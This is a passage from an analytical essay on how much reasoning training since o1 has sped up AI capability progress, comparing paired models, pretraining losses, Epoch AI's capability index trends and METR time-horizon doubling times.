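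In an invented example, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute triples a model's odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), as on a logistic S-curve. The base model scores 50%, so its odds are 1. After reasoning training it scores 75%, so its odds are 3. Pretraining alone would have needed ten times the compute to reach that score, so the gain from reasoning training is 10. If the reasoning model had scored 90%, its odds would be 9 and the gain would be 100.

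The method gave o1 a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg thought that reasoning training had most likely raised o1's total training compute by less than 20%, whereas the largest training runs, which grow about fourfold a year, take about 19 months to grow ninefold. They repeated the calculation on the hardest level of MATH and on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the competition exam, and also compared o1-preview and o3 with GPT-4o. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. They thought this was plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer, at least on these benchmarks.

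The range is that wide partly because the method magnifies small errors. In the invented example, a three-point error in the score of 75%, which is about the standard error on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, moves the gain to anywhere between 7 and 14. The method is almost useless near the top of a test, where a score of 97% implies a gain of about 1,500 and 98% implies about 3,500. Ho and Berg noted that very large gains correspond to training runs that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text to train on.

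The method also attributes all past improvement to compute, although pretraining methods improved over the same years. A curve for compute alone would be flatter. If a tenfold increase in compute really only doubles the odds, and better methods supplied the rest, then rising from 50% to 75% would take about 38 times the compute, not 10. This probably makes the published estimates too low. However, the estimates also include the benefit of longer thinking, not just of training, which raises them.

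Epoch AI's estimates cover only models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It had too few data points for Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok, no compute figures for Gemini, and no clear reasoning version of Llama. For Anthropic, it had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added. This assumption is reasonable because Anthropic describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking switched off as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gains for Claude were similar to those for OpenAI's models.

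### Eight pairs of models

Comparing scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't require compute figures, so the comparison can include companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. The table lists Epoch AI's index scores for pairs of models that probably share a base model. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds results, so a model's score can change by a few tenths of a point between versions.

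| Without reasoning training | With reasoning training | Gain in points | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024), 128.8 | o1, 142.7 | 13.9 | 7 months |
| GPT-4.1 mini, 135.8 | o4-mini, 146.4 | 10.6 | 2 days |
| GPT-4o mini, 126.9 | o1-mini, 136.6 | 9.7 | 8 weeks |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 141.8 | 7.5 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 6.6 | 25 days |
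| Qwen3-235B Instruct, 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 144.8 | 5.7 | Same day |
| Kimi K2, 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 146.1 | 5.5 | 4 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 136.2 | 1.0 | 6 weeks |

The reasoning model scored higher in every pair, by a median of seven points. Models without reasoning training have gained about six points a year, so the median gain equals a little over a year of their progress. The index's 90% uncertainty ranges overlap only for the Gemini pair.

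The DeepSeek pair looks like the cleanest of the early tests because DeepSeek released V3 and R1 less than a month apart. However, the 6.6-point gap between them probably understates what reasoning training added. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek had partly trained V3 to imitate an earlier version of R1, built on the older V2.5 model, so V3 had already absorbed some of the benefit. R1's own training also included ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples, which instead inflates the gap.

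Pairs released months apart have a different weakness, since the company could have improved the model in other ways in the meantime. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August and November 2024, but its index value rose only from 128.8 to 129.4 over six months, so ordinary updates explain very little of o1's 13.9-point gain.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 4.3 points between its June and October versions without reasoning training, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet added 7.5 over the next four months. If the ordinary improvements had continued at the same pace, reasoning training would account for only about three of those 7.5 points.

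OpenAI's three pairs each gained about 10 to 14 points, more than any other company's pair. OpenAI may have had a better method, or the other companies' starting models may have had less to gain because they had already learned from reasoning models, as V3 had. The index values can't distinguish between these explanations.

### A larger pretraining run as the alternative

OpenAI also tried the older approach of a much larger pretraining run with no reasoning training. The resulting model, GPT-4.5, came out in February 2025, about two months after o1. It scored 137.6 on the index, which is 8.8 points above GPT-4o and almost two above o1-preview, but five below o1. A small reasoning model, o3-mini, also scored higher than GPT-4.5, at 141.5.

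The two routes give another rough estimate of the compute-equivalent gain. It assumes that GPT-4.5 took ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4o and that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of index points. Each tenfold increase would then add 8.8 points, and o1's 13.9-point gain would need about 37 times the compute. That is within Epoch AI's range and above its central estimate. The calculation attributes the effects of OpenAI's other improvements between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 to pretraining compute, so the true figure could be higher.

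GPT-4.5 also gives some idea of which crossings reasoning training brought forward. The GPQA Diamond expert score is about 134 on the index. GPT-4.5 is above that, and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 134.3, is almost equal to it. Models without reasoning training would therefore probably have matched the GPQA experts by early 2025, a few months after o1 did. GPT-4.5 is below both the MATH baseline, which is near 139, and the top 1% on Codeforces, which is somewhat above 142. These positions are uncertain by several points, but they suggest that reasoning training mattered more for the mathematics and programming crossings than for GPQA.

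### Models with equal pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI made it possible to compare base models without guessing which models to pair. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5 and argued that all AI developers should track this measure. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase, and the losses have fallen much faster since early 2026.

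Pretraining loss is useful here because the later stages of training don't affect it, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI. Letting a model write a chain of thought doesn't lower its loss either, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), overfeed.news' summary of OpenAI's announcement. Two models with the same loss therefore have base models that predict text equally well, and any difference in their benchmark scores comes from something after pretraining.

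Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's losses with scores on a capability index called AECI. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart on the index. A loss of 0.904 means the model typically gave the right next piece of text a probability of about 40%, compared with about 42% for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 has the strongest base model of the four but ranks third on the index.

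AECI is a different index from Epoch AI's ECI, and OpenAI did not publish the scores. For the models here that appear on both indices, the two values differ by at most two points, so the choice of index makes little difference to the comparison.

The losses also reduce the doubt about where o3 came from. Whether OpenAI started from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or something else, o3's base model predicted the company's code about as well as GPT-4o's did, so a much stronger base model can't account for the 22 points.

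GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 index points higher, which gives a rough conversion between loss and points. At that rate, pretraining would have had to lower loss by about 0.043 to match the 15.5 points that o1 gained with no change in loss. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025, so this would have taken about two years.

OpenAI's chart shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from what happened after pretraining, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. On Epoch AI's index, most of the gain came after reasoning training began. GPT-4o was only 2.6 points above GPT-4 after 14 months, while GPT-5.2 was 24.5 points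 above GPT-4o after another 19.

Several things weaken the comparison. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models split text into pieces. Splitting the same text into more pieces changes the average loss per piece even if the model is no better at predicting the text. This could affect comparisons between GPT-4 and later models more than the comparison between GPT-4o and o1. Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that predicting text well is different from solving tasks.

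Equal loss also doesn't show which of the later stages was responsible. The 22 points include the effects of reasoning training, longer thinking and any other improvement OpenAI made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. That is a fair reading, given how little GPT-4o itself improved through ordinary updates.

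Anthropic's models fit the same pattern. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the October version, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have similar losses, and they scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI. The similar losses support Epoch AI's assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not have a much stronger base model than its predecessor. Anthropic measured loss on its own code, so its losses aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

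### Open-weight models at a fixed loss

Comparing a model with its predecessor captures the first gain from reasoning training, but it doesn't show whether reasoning models keep improving when the strength of the base model stays the same. Ivanov tested this in November 2026 in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Vladimir Ivanov took 19 reasoning models that had both an index score and an available base model. They were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion weights. He measured each base model's loss on text that appeared after every model's training data ended, so none of them could have trained on it, and adjusted the losses for the different ways the models split text. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's index score from its release date and its base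 model's loss.

At a fixed loss, the predicted score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), so two models with equally good base models, released 18 months apart, would differ by about 10 points. The best open-weight models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year. The rise at a fixed loss is 52% of that rate (interval 35% to 75%), and stronger base models would account for roughly the other half.

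This result supports the idea that gains after pretraining last for more than one release. All 19 models had already had reasoning training, so the estimate excludes the first jump a company gets from adopting the method. The yearly gain of 6.9 points is also slightly higher than the six points a year that models without reasoning training gained from all their improvements combined, including better pretraining.

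The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov got a similar estimate whether he measured loss on web pages, code or other text. This weakens one criticism of OpenAI's chart, that recent models look better on code because developers now train them on more of it. The estimate changed more when he used only one company's models, but 52% was still within the error range.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other companies do. If that tuning increased during 2025 and 2026, part of the 6.9 points would reflect better test-taking. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models because he had no loss measurements for their base models. He also left out DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his computer.

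### Better reasoning or longer thinking

A reasoning model can do better because training improved how it reasons, or because it writes much more before answering. The extra writing takes more computation for every answer, even after training is over. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is useful for separating the two effects because it can answer with extended thinking on or off.

Epoch AI calculated the compute-equivalent gain from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, and treated this as the effect of training. It then calculated the gain with extended thinking at three lengths, and treated the increase as the effect of longer thinking. The two effects were roughly equal. These gains multiply, so if a tenfold gain were split evenly, each would contribute a factor of about 3.2.

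In October 2025, Ord used the same data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* and reached a different answer. He pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes about twice as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking switched off. Epoch AI had mentioned the longer answers as a source of uncertainty but had not corrected for them. Ord corrected for them by comparing the models at equal answer length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of answer length. He extended that line to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers and counted only the gap between the line and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as the effect of training.

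| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Longer answers explain much of the disagreement between Epoch AI and Ord. On MATH, longer thinking added 28 points for about 30 times as much text, which is 19 points for each tenfold increase in length, or nearly 6 for each doubling. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking switched off should therefore score about 12 points above its predecessor, 6 from training and 6 from writing twice as much. Epoch AI's method credits all 12 to training, about a third of the 34-point total, while Ord credits only the first 6. If the answers were three times as long, the top of Epoch AI's range, its method would credit training with about 15 points. The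 two analyses also use different units, so their results would not match exactly even if they treated length the same way.

Ord's method is better for estimating what training adds at a fixed cost per answer. But it uses one pair of models and assumes a linear trend in scores, which can't hold near 0% or 100%. When he fitted S-shaped curves to the Mock AIME data, training still accounted for the smaller part of the gain. He also assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same base model as its predecessor. If its base model was better, some of the gain at equal length came from that, and reasoning training contributed even less.

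Neither split shows what would have happened without reasoning training. Before it, models gained little from writing longer chains of thought, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not have gained the 28 points just by writing 30 times as much. Training made longer answers useful, and those answers produced most of the gain, so removing either the training or the added length would have removed most of it.

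On GPQA Diamond, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.4% in June 2024, about 10 points below the 69.7% scored by OpenAI's experts. Adding the 9 points Ord attributes to training would bring it to about 68%, still just short of the experts. Adding another 15 points for longer thinking would bring it to about 83%. Ord measured these gains from the October version of the model, so the sums are only illustrative, but they suggest that a reasoning model limited to short answers could have missed the expert score.

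The split also depends on how long a company lets its models think. Raising the limit increases the share that comes from thinking, even if the training stays the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more with longer limits, and it wrote 10 to 20 times as much with extended thinking as without. Ord wanted to know how a tenfold increase in reasoning training would change the line itself, but outsiders can't measure this because each new public model also includes other improvements.

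### Tasks that gained little

Epoch AI compared the average scores of the reasoning and non-reasoning models in its pairs. It found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks, but the reasoning models scored more than five percentage points higher on most of the others.

Reasoning models have barely improved on the trend set by older models on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and on Lech Mazur's Writing benchmark, which asks for creative fiction. They are far above the trend on OTIS Mock AIME, a mathematics benchmark. Ho and Berg suggested that the difference comes from how easily a developer can check the answers, since the quality of a story is hard to score. GeoBench does have exact answers, but it depends on image understanding, and developers had probably put less effort into that than into mathematics.

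The explanation has exceptions. Scores clearly improved on VPCT, another test that involves images, and on AidanBench, which calls for creative answers to open questions. On AidanBench, o1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored GPT-4.5, a model known for good writing. Ho and Berg concluded that ease of checking probably matters, but that how much reasoning will help on a particular test is still hard to predict.

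The pattern partly matches the late-2024 cluster, in which every test has answers that a program can mark. The size of the gains also fits, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute-equivalent gain at its longest thinking setting was four times as large on OTIS Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond, and competition mathematics accounted for two of the five crossings. Models were also slower to reach human level on image-based tests such as MMMU, though VPCT shows that images alone are not an obstacle.

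The match may also be weaker outside mathematics and programming. If reasoning training helped on about 90% of benchmarks, it should have brought models closer to experts on many tests in other fields. The Virology Capabilities Test is a possible counterexample, since o1 raised the best score there only slightly. Ho and Berg also warned that benchmarks tend to have closed questions with clear answers, which suit reasoning models best. The share of ordinary work that gained nothing may therefore be higher than 10%. A count of crossings has the same bias, because most published expert scores come from such tests.

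## What the trend lines show before and after o1

Reasoning training made individual models much better, but the frontier would have kept rising without it. Its effect on the pace of progress depends on how fast models improved before and after September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight possible curves on four measures of capability. On three, the best forecasts came from a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning line starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast.

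### Eight curves on four measures

The four measures were the ECI, METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index built from the second version of WeirdML. Epoch AI extended the ECI back to March 2022 by adding an earlier score for GPT-3.5. Epoch AI also took the logarithm of the time horizon, so a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. The mathematics index combines FrontierMath, the hardest level of MATH, OTIS Mock AIME and results from the MathArena website. It works like the ECI, except that each question has its own difficulty and slope.

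The simplest of the eight curves is a straight line, which represents steady progress. The reasoning split consists of two lines that don't have to meet, so it can show a level shift, a slope change or both. A third curve is a line that can bend once, at a date estimated from the data. The other five bend upwards gradually, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

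Flexible curves usually match past results better than stiff ones, so Epoch AI judged all eight curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its error on results from the next six months. It repeated this until it had used all the data, adding one result to the fitted data each time. It then selected the curve with the smallest average error, counting large errors more than small ones. Epoch AI chose the six-month horizon in advance, which prevented it from picking one that suited a favoured curve.

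The reasoning split ranked first on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, but several upward-bending curves did nearly as well. Epoch AI tested the rankings by dropping one result at a time, or a tenth of the record at a time for daily data. It counted a curve among the best if that curve outperformed the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these trials.

The data can't distinguish a jump followed by faster linear growth from a smooth quadratic curve. Suppose, as an invented example, that an index rises six points a year for 18 months, jumps five points, and then rises 14 points a year for another 18 months. The best-fitting quadratic typically misses this path by only 1.3 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's ECI score. But the forecasts for 18 months later differ widely. Continued growth of 14 points a year would put the index 56 points above its starting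 value, while the quadratic would put it 73 points above. For this reason, Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up but did not give a precise growth rate.

Epoch AI also sorted the models into two groups by hand, which gave the reasoning split an advantage over the other curves. In its September 2026 update, it counted every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, except for seven it named, and every later model as reasoning. The non-reasoning line runs from March 2023 to February 2025, and the reasoning line from September 2024 to June 2026. The lines overlap for less than six months, so anything else that sped up progress after 2024, such as larger research budgets, would also make the reasoning line steeper.

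WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line forecast its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in their recent reinforcement learning. A program also grades WeirdML, so easy checking alone does not guarantee faster progress. The result is weak evidence against an acceleration, because the WeirdML record includes only about a year of models from before reasoning training, and Epoch AI's forecasting test on it started in January 2025, after o1.

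The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, so the shared-artefact objection to the indices also applies to them. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### How far o1 rose above the old line

The index values that Epoch AI used in September 2026 allow an estimate of the jump. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the lead in June 2024 with 130.0. An older edition of the index put Gemini 1.5 Pro ahead of it, at about 132 from May 2024, but the newer edition gives that score to the September version and 127.2 to the May version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore led until 12 September, when o1-mini reached 136.6 and o1-preview 135.8. Full o1 scored 142.7, and Epoch AI dates it to 17 December, 12 days after its launch.

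At the old rate of six points a year, the frontier would have risen 1.4 points in the 84 days between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. It rose 6.6 points, and the extra 5.3 equal almost 11 months of progress at the old rate. In the 180 days between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, the frontier would have risen 3.0 points at the old rate. It rose 12.7, and the extra 9.7 equal about 19 months of progress.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is 130 by definition, so the uncertainty is in the other models' scores. The 90% range for o1-mini is 133.0 to 138.0, which puts it 3 to 13 months ahead of the old trend. The 90% range for o1 is 140.9 to 143.7, which puts it 16 to 22 months ahead.

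The old rate is a bigger source of doubt, because six points a year is an average over a period of almost no progress and a period of fast progress. The best non-reasoning score rose only 0.3 points in almost a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's model of February 2024, then 11.1 points over the next 12 months, ending with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which includes models from as far back as December 2021, gives a rate of 8.3 points a year before the trend changed, with a 90% range of 6 to 11. The table converts the jumps into months of progress at each of these rates.

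| Old rate, in points a year | Source of the rate | o1-mini's lead over trend | o1's lead over trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Non-reasoning models, 2023 to early 2025 | 11 months (3–13) | 19 months (16–22) |
| 8.3 | All record-setting models before the bend | 7 months (2–9) | 12 months (10–14) |
| 11 | Non-reasoning models, February 2024 to February 2025 | 4 months (0–6) | 8 months (6–9) |

The rate of 11 points a year is probably too high for a baseline, because it is measured from the end of a stall and includes GPT-4.5, which had an unusually large pretraining run. Even at that rate, o1 was eight months ahead of the trend. The higher rate also gives little support to the claim that steady progress produced the cluster, since the frontier would have risen three points in the 99 days, while the expert thresholds span at least eight.

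Epoch AI's two fitted lines give a smaller figure for the one-off jump. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. The rest of o1's lead comes from the reasoning line's steeper slope over the next three months and from o1 scoring above that line.

### Why the fitted bend comes before o1

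Epoch AI's earlier analysis, covering 149 models up to December 2025, dated the bend in the trend to 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. A bend caused by reasoning training should not appear before reasoning models did. The analysis fitted two connected lines to the 17 models that had set a record on the ECI, trying 5,000 dates for the breakpoint and keeping the one with the smallest error. The index rose 8.3 points per year before the breakpoint and 15.5 points per year after it.

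The bent line scored better than a straight one on two standard tests that penalise extra parameters, by about 13 to 1 and 6 to 1. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 record-holders 2,000 times, the bent line scored better in 90% of the samples on one test and about 80% on the other. This is moderate evidence of a bend but poor evidence of when it happened. The 90% range for the breakpoint runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, a span of 17 months that ends 24 days before the release of o1-preview.

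Two analyses of METR's time horizon data put the breakpoint in the trend about six months apart. Epoch AI put it in October 2024, just after o1-preview, and estimated an acceleration of 40%. A forum analyst refitted the data thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the points each time, and got a median date in late April 2024, with 95% of the estimates falling before the middle of May.

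Epoch AI's method explains much of the early breakpoint date on the ECI, because it required the two lines to meet at the breakpoint and so could not fit a sudden jump. The separate lines from September 2026 are 4.7 points apart when o1-preview arrives, and the steeper one gains 7.8 points a year on the other. Extended backwards, they cross 4.7 / 7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024. A jump in September 2024 followed by faster growth can therefore look like a bend in the spring if the fit does not allow jumps. Resampling can't fix this, because every refit has the same restriction.

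A fitted bend in early 2024 could also partly reflect the end of the stall after GPT-4, which would not require a new training method.

A third explanation is that a form of reinforcement learning had improved models before o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the strongest candidate, because it made the largest early gain on METR's time horizon among the models in the table, and Epoch AI classes it as non-reasoning. The horizons below are from METR's original set of tasks, as collected by Epoch AI.

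| Model | Release | ECI | Time horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 19 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | 134.3 | 30 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 39 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 91 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 137 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 289 |

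Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than doubled the previous best time horizon, which was under nine minutes. On the ECI, it was only 1.2 points ahead of GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning on checkable coding problems would produce a large gain on software tasks and a small one elsewhere. Outsiders have suggested that Anthropic trained the model this way, but better coding data would produce the same pattern of scores. If they are right, the early bend in the trend was still due to reinforcement learning, but not to the long chains of thought that o1 introduced.

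The time horizon shows almost no jump at o1-preview, which scored only slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed it six weeks later. From June to December 2024, the best horizon rose from 19 to 39 minutes, a rate of one doubling every 168 days, which is only a little faster than METR's long-run rate of one every 196 days. The ECI rose 12.7 points over the same months. At the usual five points per doubling, that would correspond to a nearly sixfold rise in time horizon.

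The horizon grew faster after o1, from 39 to 91 minutes in the four months to o3, which is a doubling every 98 days. The ECI rose only 4.4 points in the same period. One plausible reason the horizon lagged is that the ECI contains many exam-style questions, which a model can answer by thinking longer, whereas METR's tasks also require a model to run code and recover from mistakes over many steps. Models passed expert level in late 2024 mostly on exam-style tests, so those results coincide with the jump in the ECI.

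METR's scale may also have exaggerated the early bend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Difficulty turned out to be nearly the same across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

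From GPT-4 until the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best models were in the flat region, where longer tasks are not much harder for AI. Small gains in ability during 2024 would therefore have produced large gains in time horizon, making the trend appear to speed up before reasoning models arrived. Correcting for this makes the growth after o1 more impressive, because it happened in the region where longer tasks are harder for AI.

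Of the three explanations, the restriction on jumps best explains the April date on the ECI. Earlier reinforcement learning is the best candidate for the June 2024 gain on METR's tasks, although the evidence is indirect. Neither early date is precise enough to rule out reasoning training as the cause of the larger change.

### Whether the old rate returned after o1

In 2025, the ECI kept rising faster than it had before o1, which it would not have done if o1 had brought only a one-time jump. It rose from 142.7 with o1 to 156.2 with GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model from February 2026, or 12 points a year. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, had reached 162.5, which raised the average since o1 to 13.4 points a year.

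The forecasts of a one-time gain allowed for a temporary period of faster progress, so they need a second test. In his essay, Josh You expected the easy growth in reasoning compute to end by 2026. The table shows where the frontier would have been on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, if progress had returned to its pre-o1 rate either straight after o1 or after GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025.

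| Old rate, in points a year | If it returned after o1 | If it returned after December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 151.5 | 158.0 |
| 8.3 | 154.9 | 159.2 |
| 11 | 158.9 | 160.5 |

Claude Fable 5's 90% range runs from 159.3 to 165.8. All three forecasts in the middle column fall below it, the last one narrowly. A single jump in late 2024 followed by ordinary progress therefore doesn't fit this index, unless ordinary progress is at least as fast as the 11 points a year that non-reasoning models gained in their best year. A return to six points a year after December 2025 also gives a forecast below the range, while a return to 8.3 gives one on the edge and a return to 11 gives one inside.

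How to describe the change since o1 also depends on which earlier rate is used. The new rate of 13.4 points a year is more than double the earlier rate of six, which is clearly a slope change. If the earlier rate was 11, the rise is about a fifth, and most of the effect of reasoning models would be the level shift at the start. The longer baseline is better because a single year that begins after a stall is a selective choice. But some of the "two to three times faster" comes from including the slow year after GPT-4 in that baseline.

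GPT-4 brought a jump in scores but not a faster pace of improvement afterward. In the older edition of the index, it beat GPT-3.5 by about seven points in March 2023, slightly more than o1-mini's gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best score then stalled, whereas it rose by 12.4 points in the year after o1. The size of GPT-4's jump is very uncertain because GPT-3.5's score has a wide range, from 104 to 122.

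According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026, so better base models may also explain part of the ECI's rise in 2026. That change cannot explain 2025, when the ECI rose at 12.6 points a year between o1 and GPT-5.2 Pro. The ECI's trend does not seem to have bent a second time in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note on why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, did not. The note's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output.

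In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Claude Fable 5 had led for 12 weeks and was still ahead. That is not yet a sign of slowing, because o1 led for almost 15 weeks before Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it. By mid-August, the trend line for reasoning models had reached 164.5, and the 90% range for the next record-holder started at 161.2. Claude Fable 5's score was below the line but still within that range.

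### How fast METR's time horizon doubles

METR's doubling times point the same way as the ECI but are less stable. In January 2026, METR released a new version of its task set with 228 tasks, up from 170 (METR, 2026). METR re-estimated 14 models and kept the old estimates for models from before 2023.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year, new tasks |
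|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time is shorter for later starting years, which is consistent with acceleration. However, the size of the acceleration depends on the tasks. On the new task set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes make the trend line steeper, even though the models are the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

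The last row also depends on few models, and it counts the months before o1. Estimates by calendar year separate the periods better. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in early 2025. On the original tasks, the horizon grew from 39 minutes with o1 to 289 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 eleven months later, a doubling every 119 days. By these figures, most of the speed-up came after o1, and it was smaller than the 89-day figure suggests.

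The estimated doubling time since 2023 has changed little as newer models have been added. Dror Poleg's dashboard, which uses METR's results for 26 models and runs to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 and 188 days over the whole record.

The trend also holds up under different estimates of human time. METR's estimate of how long a task takes people ignores failed human attempts and treats the result as exact. In November 2026, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the missing uncertainty, and no variation moved the doubling time by more than 10%. Counting the failed attempts did raise the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, but an error that affects all the horizons equally shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The check could not rule out that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which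 would affect the slope.

METR's time-horizon estimates became much less precise in 2026, the year when a return to seven-month doublings should have shown up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of just over five hours on the new tasks. Seven-month doublings would have given about seven hours for Opus 4.6, and four-month doublings about eight, so the estimate fits both rates.

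Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. She attributes the wide range to a shortage of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

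METR responded with longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) and wrote that capabilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

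METR's choice of tasks has shaped its trend from the start. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview with Filan, METR researcher David Rein gave three reasons for concentrating on software: it matters for the risks METR studies, developers focus on it, and a program can check the results. Reasoning training also works best where developers focus and a program can check the results. METR began measuring open-ended judgement only recently, so it has no comparable record from before o1 to show whether progress on it has sped up.

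## Whether to expect similar jumps

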